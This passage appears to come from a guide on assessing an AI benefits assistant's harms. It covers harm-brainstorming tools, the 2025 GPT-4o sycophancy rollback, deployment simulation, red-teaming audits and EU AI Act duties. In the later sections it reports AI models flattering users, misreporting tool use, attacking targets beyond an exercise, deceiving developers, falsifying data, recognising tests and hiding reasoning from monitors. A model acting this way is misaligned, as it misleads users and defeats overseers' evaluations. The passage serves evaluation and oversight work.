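| Interaction modality | 0.489 | Match | |
| **Total** | | **4.570** | **1.998** |

The airline chatbot ranks far higher than the calculator case. Text similarity has a weight of 0.503 and runs from −1 to 1, so it could narrow the gap by only about 1 point. This ranking makes sense if the team is worried about invented rules, but the calculator case is more informative about what happens to a family when its payments stop. The formula adds up matches regardless of which shared features caused the failure.

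The weights come from GPT-4o's ratings of 50,000 pairs of products and incidents. It rated each pair from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including relevance to the product's context. The researchers averaged each pair's ratings and rescaled the result, so that an average of 4, for example, became 0.75. Training then adjusted the weights until the program's scores were close to these rescaled averages.

To test RiskLens, Tang and colleagues compared it with a simpler method that ranks incidents only by the similarity of the descriptions. They took the top five recommendations from each method for 50 new products and used GPT-4o to pick the more relevant incident in each pair. It picked the RiskLens recommendation in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%). For an email marketing tool, RiskLens recommended a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, while the simpler method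 recommended one in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous challenge. For products collected after the training period, RiskLens recommendations were picked in 128 of 150 comparisons (85.3%).

These results are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4o both supplied the training ratings and judged the comparison, so RiskLens, unlike its rival, had learned to imitate the judge. One author judged 50 of the pairs and a second checked those judgements, which matched GPT-4o's in 86% of cases. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, although neither author was independent of the study. Even perfectly accurate judgements of relevance would not show whether teams that use RiskLens prevent more harm.

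The user study has a similar limit. The 21 participants, who were graduate students and researchers, each drew a diagram of their plan for assessing a product's risks, used RiskLens, and then revised the plan. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 qualities they were asked about, such as completeness and rigour. Nobody else rated the plans, and no comparison group spent the same time thinking without RiskLens.

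The participants' criticisms were more informative. One pointed out that an incident about missing consent might not apply to a company that had already obtained consent. Others wanted the program to consider vulnerable groups, the country's laws and existing safeguards. The researchers added 13 features and retrained the program, and GPT-4o then preferred it to the simpler method in 224 of 245 comparisons (91.4%). This doesn't show an improvement on the earlier 86.2%, because the researchers had also rewritten the judging criteria to reflect the same comments. The weight for a matching country was only 0.087, about a tenth of the weight for deployment setting, although several participants had stressed how much laws differ between countries.

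### Harms written by language models

A language model can place a familiar failure in a new setting and describe who might suffer. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) did this with a table that listed affected people in the rows and kinds of error in the columns. Each cell produced an unfinished sentence, such as one about how a job applicant might suffer if a hiring system wrongly rejected them. Online workers and GPT-3 then completed the sentences.

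People and GPT-3 produced 4,113 examples of harms across five scenarios, and the researchers judged only 7% of them meaningless. In a scenario about monitoring employees' messages, people's answers covered an average of 13.7 types of harm for each affected group and GPT-3's covered 14.1, but together they covered 19.2. All nine professionals who reviewed the results found sensible harms that they thought they would have missed, though some worried about the effort of going through more than 800 examples per scenario.

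*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such help has a lasting effect. The Farsight tool works inside the software in which people write instructions for a language model, and shows them related news stories and possible model-generated harms. Participants listed harms for one task without help, used one of three aids on a second, and then listed harms for a third without help. On average, those who had used Farsight listed 2.42 more harms in the third task than in the first, and those who had used a simpler version listed 3.00 more. Those who had used existing written guides listed 0.14 fewer, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the gains.

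On average, the raters judged the extra harms to be no more likely or severe, but they hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. Ratings that noisy could easily hide a real difference, so the study is poor evidence about the importance of the harms, though it is good evidence about how many there were.

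*ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to suggest uses of a technology and classify their risk under the EU's AI Act. In nine studies of facial recognition, 25 practitioners rated the uses as realistic and the classifications as 94.5% accurate. BLIP (Tang and colleagues, 2024) extracts undesirable consequences of digital technologies from online articles, then summarises and sorts them so that researchers can find ones they didn't know about.

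The same fault can harm people differently depending on their role. In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) wrote 40 scenarios that combined two uses of AI (diagnosing disease and hiring), five types of bias and four roles, such as patient or developer. A group of 251 students chose up to two harms from a list for each scenario they saw, and GPT-4 did the same for all 40. Damage to health was the most common choice for patients, and lost opportunity was the most common for job applicants. When the diagnostic system had been tested on unrepresentative data, the most common choice for its developers was extra work.

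With about 16 answers per scenario, the evidence that different biases lead people to expect different harms was strong for only one of the eight combinations of use and role. The fixed list of harms also shaped the answers. It had no entry for damage to reputation, and many students chose "diminished health and well-being" as the harm to a hospital. Tantalaki and colleagues interpret this choice as meaning damage to the hospital's reputation. They had also removed harms to society as a whole from the list because these are hard to trace to one decision. The city's team can ask about each fault once for every role, as this study did, but it should let people answer in their own words.

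### No test against later harms

These studies measured whether suggestions seemed relevant, realistic or new to the people and models judging them. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* trained models on harms reported in the news and assessed their output in a similar way, for coherence, structure, relevance and plausibility. None of this work reports checking the generated harms against those a system later caused. Someone may have done so elsewhere, but without such a test, nobody can say how many real harms these tools would catch.

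How plausible a harm sounds is a poor guide to whether it will happen. Some harms that sound likely never happen, while the damage to the ozone layer would have sounded far-fetched in advance. The RiskLens study doesn't show whether suggested harms occurred with its later products, because the researchers checked which incidents seemed relevant to those products, not what went wrong with them. Studies that compare incidents with company filings are about which risks firms disclosed, not whether suggested harms later happened.

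Researchers could test how well a language model predicts harms by using it to generate a list of possible harms for each of 200 products on its launch date. The model's training must have ended before the launches, because its training data might otherwise include news of the harms. Two years later, people who hadn't seen the lists would record what had gone wrong. The researchers would then count how many of those harms were on the model's lists and how many were on lists that people had written in an afternoon.

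All the lists would have to be the same length. A list of 500 harms might include nine of the ten that later occurred, but a team with time to investigate only 20 could easily pick none of the nine. A shorter list that included six would be more useful. The researchers would also need to look beyond news reports, or models would score well for predicting what journalists write about.

### Combining people's ideas with generated ones

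For *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten workshops in which 54 people assessed either a companion chatbot or a system for allocating donor kidneys, with or without help from a language model. For the chatbot, teams with the model produced 48% more benefits, risks and remedies than teams without it. Raters considered these ideas more plausible but no more original. For the kidney system, where the teams had less knowledge to build on, the model improved quality very little. People tended to think of longer-term risks that involved whole systems, while the model mostly suggested risks related to its own kind of technology.

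Participants preferred to come up with their own ideas before asking the model. In earlier workshops, a version that offered ideas without being asked had struck some people as intrusive or patronising. One participant also noticed that, when time was short, teammates became "less critical of what the tool said". Govers and colleagues didn't compare teams that started with their own ideas with teams that started with the model's, so they can't show that teams find more harms by starting with their own. Doing so does preserve ideas that people might drop after reading a confidently worded list, and it takes no extra work. Buçinca and colleagues likewise recommend using generated harms mainly as a second check.

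The city's team could work as follows:

1. Each member, and each tenant who takes part, lists harms alone for half an hour. The team then combines the lists.
2. The team reads about ten past incidents, some involving chatbots and some involving benefits offices. For each one, it asks what made the failure possible, whether the same conditions exist in the city, and what would prevent it.
3. It asks a language model for harms, taking one role and one fault at a time. Each answer must say who is harmed and how.
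4. It discards duplicates and harms that it can show are impossible, and writes down the reason for each.
5. It traces the rest with a method such as STPA and decides what to test or change.

The team should take the most care when discarding harms, and discard one only when someone can name what prevents it. If the team drops whatever seems unlikely, it will lose the harms it had failed to imagine and keep the ones it already believed in. For example, it can drop "the assistant pays a benefit to the wrong person" because the assistant has no access to payments. It should keep "a violent partner asks how to remove someone from a joint tenancy", even if this is rare, until someone has tried the question on the assistant.

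Asking three models instead of one has limited benefit, because the models were trained on much of the same text and are likely to have the same gaps. Neither models nor online workers can replace tenants who have been through an eviction. Buçinca and colleagues warn that a model can repeat stereotypes about the groups it describes, and that online workers are disproportionately young and white.

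### Signs of misuse

Long lists of possible harms are easy to produce and can look like thorough work. One professional in the *AHA!* interviews imagined telling an executive that a project had 700 legal issues in order to get a larger budget. That number would mostly reflect how many examples someone had asked for.

A team can check whether a suggested harm is specific enough by replacing the system's name with another one. "The system may be biased, violate privacy and reduce trust" is as true of a music recommender as of the city assistant, so a tester can't act on it. Govers and colleagues told their participants that "mental health" was too vague a risk for a companion chatbot, but that a sycophantic relationship with the chatbot was specific enough for a developer to act on. Other warning signs are wording copied from the model, the same remedy for every harm (often "educate users"),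 and no record of anything the team rejected.

If the team collects 80 harms and the assistant, its training and the advice line all stay the same, that is the clearest sign that nobody used the list, although the team may have already dealt with every harm. The city can check by asking the team to name the test, safeguard or design decision that deals with each serious harm, and its date.

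## Testing for behaviour that no test was written for

On Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI later wrote that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists replies that users reported, including one that endorsed a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI staff watched the early reactions over the weekend, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

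The company had reviewed the update in four ways and tested it extensively before launch, but nobody had written a test for this behaviour.

### How the update passed review

OpenAI had made several changes at once, including to how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and how recent its data were. Another change added a reward signal to training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

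| Review | What it involved | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Sets of questions on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Spot checks | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly requests from malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | No measure of sycophancy |
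| A/B tests | A small number of users try the new model, and staff compare ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because one of its measures was the thumbs-up rating, which the model had just been trained to earn. A model trained to get high ratings will probably get them in a trial too. The city would make the same mistake if it trained its assistant on ratings and then used ratings to check the result. A/B tests are also experiments on real people, which raises ethical problems of its own.

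The safety evaluations that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, whereas sycophancy harms people who ask in good faith. OpenAI also tested for deception and invented facts, but used those results more to track progress than to block a release.

The only remaining warning came from testers, some of whom had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good figures and launched the update because users in the trial had responded well. It now says this was the wrong decision.

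### What OpenAI could have foreseen

Sycophancy was a known danger. OpenAI had prohibited it in the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Georgetown Law cites a 2023 study by Anthropic, another AI developer, in which models trained to predict human preferences often rated well-written sycophantic answers above more accurate ones. Public test sets for sycophancy also existed. A reasonable developer adding a reward for users' approval would have recognised the danger.

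The missing test could have been short. According to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news article from October 2026, OpenAI has measured sycophantic replies from GPT-4o at 14.5% in targeted tests. At that rate, the chance of seeing at least one such reply to 20 questions is

1 − (1 − 0.145)^20 ≈ 0.96.

Other parts of the failure were harder to foresee. Changes that had each looked good on their own had a bad effect together. OpenAI also says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had even a year earlier. This made the failure more dangerous, because wrongly encouraging someone to stop taking medication does more harm than falsely praising a poem.

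OpenAI knew about the testers' unease but gave it less weight than the trial. That decision may have been less careless than it looks in hindsight, because the unease was vague and testers may feel the same about many models that turn out fine. OpenAI doesn't report how often that happens.

A team can test a hunch by asking the tester for the five replies that made them uneasy, writing 100 similar prompts and running them on both the old version and the new one. For the city assistant, this would take about an afternoon.

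### Evidence on the fixes

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to spot checks, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had said it focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

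Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for anyone independent to verify them. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported by PCWPlus, sycophantic replies in targeted tests fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to below 6% with GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, they fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI has also widened its testing. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes mental-health tests with simulated users and a section on cases that real users had flagged, neither of which appeared in its description of the 2025 reviews.

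Evidence from the wider industry is less encouraging. Experts told Fortune (2025) that there was no easy fix for sycophancy, and later studies support them. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, describes research published in *Science* in March 2026 that gave 11 models real requests for personal advice. People answering such requests approved of the writer's behaviour 39% of the time, and the models' average was 49 percentage points higher. According to figures Willison quotes, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Губайловский's Russian news report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (November 2026) covers a Stanford study of language models' known weaknesses. Almost half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers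 first described them, but sycophancy was one of three that had worsened.

These studies define sycophancy differently, so their percentages aren't comparable. They also don't test OpenAI's most important promise for pre-deployment assessment, that a tester's doubts can now stop a launch. To check that, an outsider would need to know which launches OpenAI had delayed and why.

### Deployment simulation

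Ordinary conversations contain many situations that fixed tests leave out. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents a way to use them, called *deployment simulation*. The research paper behind it, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gives five steps:

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it, including the old reply.
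2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the list.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for grading each one, and count how often each occurs. These counts are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

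Suppose the city assistant has been running since April and the provider has a new version ready in September. In one old conversation, a tenant asked about rent arrears, received a correct answer and then wrote that it was probably safe to ignore the letter because the landlord was a friend. The provider gives the new version the conversation up to that point and lets it reply. If the new version agrees with the tenant, the audit may have found a fault through a prompt that no test writer would have invented.

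The last step is valuable even when the forecast is wrong, because the provider learns how far to trust the next one. Ordinary test scores rarely include an estimate of how often a fault will appear in use, so nobody can check them in this way.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, running from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and lying about tool use, and used another model to grade the replies. For nine kinds of forbidden content, they compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real requests that had made earlier models misbehave.

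The simulation correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92%), against 7 of 13 (54%) for the challenging prompts. These cases were pooled from three launches and include only behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times. It is reasonable to care most about large changes, but nobody knows before release which behaviours will change a lot.

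The forecasts of the rates themselves had a median error of 1.5 times. If a behaviour really occurs in 10 replies out of 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 7. Some forecasts were much worse. The table shows two close forecasts for GPT-5.4 and three bad ones, as rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
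| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting facts it has indicated are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In each bad case, the simulation predicted that the rate would fall, but it rose. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulation's software and the live service, not from changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the live service, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

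A simpler alternative to the simulation was to assume that each behaviour would remain as common as it had been with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this assumption on 11 of the 20 behaviours but no more accurate overall. It did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A provider could therefore use the simulation to warn of large changes, while expecting some false warnings.

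The researchers registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April 2026. The model was in use by then, but no one on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The main results use the later forecasts, which are a fair test of the method because the team could not fit them to the outcomes. However, these forecasts came too late to inform the decision to release the model. After seeing the outcomes, the team also corrected two mistakes in the rival forecasts, and both corrections made the simulation look worse by comparison.

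### Discovering new behaviour

*Calculator hacking*, the last row of the table, is the best evidence that the method can find something new. It appeared with GPT-5.1, which used its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for the answer. According to OpenAI, as quoted by the forum user Jayjader, the cause was a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools, and calculator hacking made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour after release.

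Williams and colleagues report that an audit of simulated replies would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but they established this afterwards, when they already knew about the behaviour. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. The simulation then badly underestimated the rate of the same behaviour in GPT-5.4, so a method that has found a fault once may still forecast its rate poorly.

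Rare behaviour is also hard to find. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure anything that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Discovering a new kind of fault takes more examples than measuring a familiar one. For the audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, the researchers assumed that they would notice any new fault that appeared at least 10 times. A fault is almost certain to appear that often only if it is common enough to appear 20 times on average, or in about 1 in 35,000 conversations. By the same rule, an audit of the city's 100,000 monthly conversations would reliably find only new faults that occur about 20 times a month or more.

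Someone also has to recognise that a behaviour is a fault. Sycophancy isn't among the 20 behaviours, and the study didn't include the GPT-4o update. A simulation in April 2025 would probably have produced many flattering replies, but an auditor with no instructions about flattery might have judged them friendly and helpful.

### Where past conversations mislead

The forecasts depend on people using the new model much as they used the old one. Usage can change within a year, as OpenAI found with personal advice, or as soon as a new feature is released. If the city lets tenants upload photographs of court letters, none of the old conversations will show what happens when a photograph is blurred. For technical reasons, the OpenAI study excluded conversations with attached files, so its forecasts provide little evidence about them.

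The city's larger problem is that its first release has no past conversations. The provider could start with advisers' notes of telephone calls or, to get residents' own words, emails to the advice line. It could also use public data such as WildChat. Williams and colleagues repeated their study with 100,000 WildChat conversations for each of three models. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their estimated rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. WildChat is therefore useful for testing a general chatbot, but few of its users will have asked about eviction in this city.

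Systems that act are also harder to test safely. If the assistant could file claims, letting an unreleased version work on the live benefits system might cause the harm that the test was meant to prevent. In tests of software agents at OpenAI, Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools. At first, a judge model asked to tell real runs from simulated ones mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the imitating model received the original conversation, a copy of the code, records of past tool use and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

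Replaying one reply at a time also misses harm that happens outside the conversation or builds up slowly. Preliminary experiments with longer simulated conversations didn't noticeably improve OpenAI's estimates, but those estimates covered only what the model wrote, not what people did next. The research Lee describes followed people a little further. In an experiment with 2,405 participants, those who talked once with a sycophantic AI became more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise or make up. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were keener to use it again, so asking them to rate it would have concealed the harm.

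Much of that harm falls on people who never used the system. If the city assistant always takes the tenant's side in a quarrel with a neighbour, each reply may look kind and contain no false statement. A grader who reads one answer at a time would find it hard to spot the harm to the neighbour or the longer queues that weak claims cause. The city can see these effects only in complaints, waiting times and surveys.

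### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose the city collects 3,000 questions that represent what residents will ask, and advisers find no harmful answers. If the true rate of harmful answers is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^3,000, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.001. Any higher rate would produce at least one harmful answer more than 95% of the time, so the city can rule out rates above 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence.

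In general, *n* clean tests rule out rates above about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 100,000 conversations a month, the city would get these limits:

| Clean tests | Highest rate not ruled out | Harmful answers a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
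| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |

The last column gives upper limits. The true rate could be far lower, but 3,000 tests with no harmful answers aren't enough to show that it is. One harmful answer among the 3,000 would raise the limit from 100 a month to about 158.

The calculation also assumes that the graders never miss a harmful answer. If they miss one in five, the limit after 3,000 apparently clean tests is 125 a month. The calculation doesn't work if the team wrote 100 questions and reworded each one 30 times, because an assistant that handles one version correctly will probably handle the others too.

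An adviser would need 10,000 hours to read 300,000 answers at two minutes each. The city can do better by testing more heavily where it expects serious harm. If 2% of conversations concern eviction, a representative sample of 3,000 contains only 60 of them. Even if all 60 pass, the failure rate could still be as high as 5%, or 100 of the 2,000 eviction conversations in a month. If all 3,000 tests were about eviction and all passed, the upper limit would be 2 failures a month, and 6,000 tests would lower it to 1. Eviction tests don't measure failures on other subjects, so the city should also keep a smaller representative sample.

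Large numbers matter only for rare harms. Sycophancy in GPT-4o was common enough for 20 well-chosen questions to reveal it.

### Red-teaming and automated audits

Red-teamers choose the prompts most likely to cause a rare failure, so they can find faults that a simulation of a million conversations would miss. OpenAI gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, and says that red-teaming and other targeted tests remain necessary alongside simulation.

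Language models now do some of the work in open-ended audits. One model plays the user, and sometimes the surrounding software, and adapts to what the tested model does. Another model or a person then reads the transcripts. Auditors can try thousands of situations this way with little effort, including long conversations that a simulation of single replies would not cover.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, describes such an audit by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute used a version of an auditing tool called Inspect Petri, in which language models simulated all the tools that Astra used. When given difficult cybersecurity exercises, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise. For example, it wrote malicious code for a simulated open-source project and invented identities to deceive the project's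 developers.

Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A small change to the instructions reduced the rate by a factor of about 30. Red-teaming and audits can establish that a model is capable of some behaviour and what prompts it, but the rates they measure depend on the scenarios the testers chose, so those rates don't show how often the behaviour will occur in ordinary use.

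An open-ended audit is also limited in what it covers. OpenAI notes that the institute's evaluations covered a narrow range of undesired behaviours and could have missed many others. For the same release, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A provider needs both kinds of test, because the simulation covered ordinary work and the audit covered extreme situations.

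The city could start by having benefits officers and tenants red-team the assistant for a few hours, trying to get bad advice from it. An auditing model could then play 500 invented residents and report anything that would worry a housing adviser, whether or not it was on the list of hazards. To test for sycophancy, the auditing model could describe the same dispute once as the tenant and once as the landlord. The assistant should explain the law the same way both times, rather than side with whoever is asking.

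### Models that recognise tests

These methods all depend on a model behaving in tests as it would in use. This is harder to assume now that models can often tell the difference. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It identified between 98.9% and 100% of the traditional tests, apparently from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, so it seemed unable to tell those two apart.

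A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested without that prompt. GPT-5.2's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, included the possibility that it was being tested in 26.8% of tests for scheming but only 1.2% of tests for cheating on tasks. It may have recognised other tests without writing this down.

This matters if recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, and OpenAI says recognition has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. Suppose a model recognises half of the tests and always behaves well on those. Of 3,000 clean tests, only 1,500 are then informative, and the highest rate of harmful answers the city can't rule out doubles to 1 in 500, or 200 a month. If the model recognises 99% of the tests, only 30 are informative, and the limit rises to 1 in 10. If it recognised them all, more tests of the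 same kind would not help.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, met this problem with Astra, which it had only three days to test. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra mentioned being under evaluation in 41% of samples at one level of reasoning effort and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. Earlier in 2026, according to Ivanov, Apollo had been unable to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 properly for the same reason.

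Recognising that it is being tested can make a model look either better or worse than it is. In the cybersecurity audit, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and the UK AI Security Institute couldn't tell how much this affected its actions. If Astra attacked outside targets only when it correctly judged them to be fake, the audit would exaggerate the danger. But models can misjudge this, and the institute noted earlier security incidents in which other companies' models had described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their permissions.

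Testers often rely on the chain of thought to see whether a model suspects a test or is knowingly deceiving someone, but this evidence is weakening. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better at controlling what it wrote there. A forecast based on the chain of thought could therefore show less deception only because the model had written less about it.

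Even without any scheming, the city assistant may answer questions more carefully when they look like an exam. A tidy question with one correct date looks more like an exam than a misspelt message that mentions the court halfway through a complaint about damp. The assessors can put 200 questions to the assistant in both forms and compare the error rates. The untidy questions may just be harder, but they are closer to what residents will write, so the city should plan for the error rate they produce.

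## Writing the impact assessment that laws and standards ask for

By this stage the city's team has a statement of the objective, a list of hazards and several thousand test results, probably in different files kept by different people. The impact assessment puts them into one document that a councillor, a regulator or a tenants' group can check. It lists the harms and the planned remedies, gives the evidence for each harm, and names the person responsible for dealing with it.

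An entry is useful if a reader could find out that it is wrong. The entry "The assistant may give inaccurate advice, and staff will monitor this" can hardly be wrong. A better entry would be: "In 6 of 3,000 test questions about eviction, the assistant told a tenant with a court date that no deadline applied. From 1 March it will ask for the date on the papers and offer a call with an adviser. The head of housing advice will repeat the test on 15 March."

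### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

No law can require people to foresee everything, so legislators have to decide how much foresight to require. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, does this with two definitions. A system's *intended purpose* is the use that the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside that purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

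Suppose the provider's instructions describe the city assistant as a source of general information. A housing officer who pastes its answer into a formal decision is misusing it, but the provider should expect this from busy staff. The provider also can't narrow the assistant's purpose through small print alone. If it promises in its brochure that the assistant will tell residents which benefits they will receive, that promise also helps define the purpose.

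These definitions matter most for *high-risk* systems, meaning those whose uses the Act treats as especially dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under Article 9, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout the system's life. The provider has to:

- identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system as intended
- estimate the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse
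- take account of what it learns after release
- adopt measures that bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level
- test the system before release against measures and thresholds chosen in advance.

The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. This includes the risk that the assistant invents deadlines, but not the risk that the city closes its telephone line, which the provider can't prevent. The duty also excludes harms that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, until somebody discovers them.

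A new ban applies a similar test to one kind of harm. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers providers whose systems are meant to produce such material. It also covers providers whose systems lack adequate safeguards and make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. A company therefore can't defend an image editor by pointing out that it was designed for another purpose. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the prohibited purpose.

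### What Article 27 requires of deployers

A provider may know little about a particular city's courts or how many advisers the city employs. Article 27 of the EU AI Act therefore requires some deployers to complete a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use a high-risk system. *Fundamental rights impact assessments accountability paper and practice*, by the civil-society organisation ECNL, traces the idea to the human rights checks that the United Nations expects of businesses and to the data protection assessments that EU law already required.

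The European Commission's *Article 27* applies the duty to public bodies, and to private organisations that provide public services, for all the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act except critical infrastructure, such as water supply and road traffic. The duty also applies to any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* mentions housing and social services among the public services that private organisations may provide, so a charity that ran the advice service for the city could be covered too.

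The assessment has six parts. The right-hand column shows what the city might write.

| Required content | Entry for the city assistant |
|---|---|
| The deployer's processes in which it will use the system | Residents ask the assistant before phoning an adviser, or instead of phoning |
| How long and how often it will use the system | All day from April, for about 100,000 conversations a month |
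| The categories of people likely to be affected | Users, their families, and residents who wait longer for an adviser |
| The specific risks of harm to those people, using the provider's information | A tenant with a court date believes that no deadline applies |
| How people will oversee the system | An adviser checks 200 answers a month and takes urgent calls about eviction |
| What the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including governance and complaints | A named manager can switch off advice on eviction, and a duty lawyer helps the tenant |

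The deployer must send the results to the *market surveillance authority*, the national regulator that enforces the Act. If any of the six parts becomes out of date, the deployer must update it. The deployer may reuse an existing assessment in similar cases. Under Article 27, the deployer does not have to wait for the authority's approval.

It is unclear whether the city assistant counts as high-risk. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. An assistant that only explains the rules is probably outside this category, while one that recommends to staff which claims to reject is inside. An assistant that asks for a resident's income and replies that they don't qualify is harder to classify, because the city has made no decision but the resident may never apply.

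Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, points out that the Act uses a closed list of high-risk cases. A list lets organisations find out in advance whether they are covered. But a tenant who misses a hearing loses their home whether or not the list covers the assistant. The city would be wise to write the assessment even if its lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't require it.

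### The position in December 2026

Deployers don't have to comply with Article 27 until 2 December 2027. The original start date was in August 2026, but the July amendment postponed it. The EU's lawmakers explained that technical standards and national arrangements for checking systems were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

The missing standards matter because a provider that follows a *harmonised standard*, one written at the Commission's request and published in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on providers' quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the others. Until those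 appear, a provider must decide for itself what adequate risk management involves, and a regulator may later disagree.

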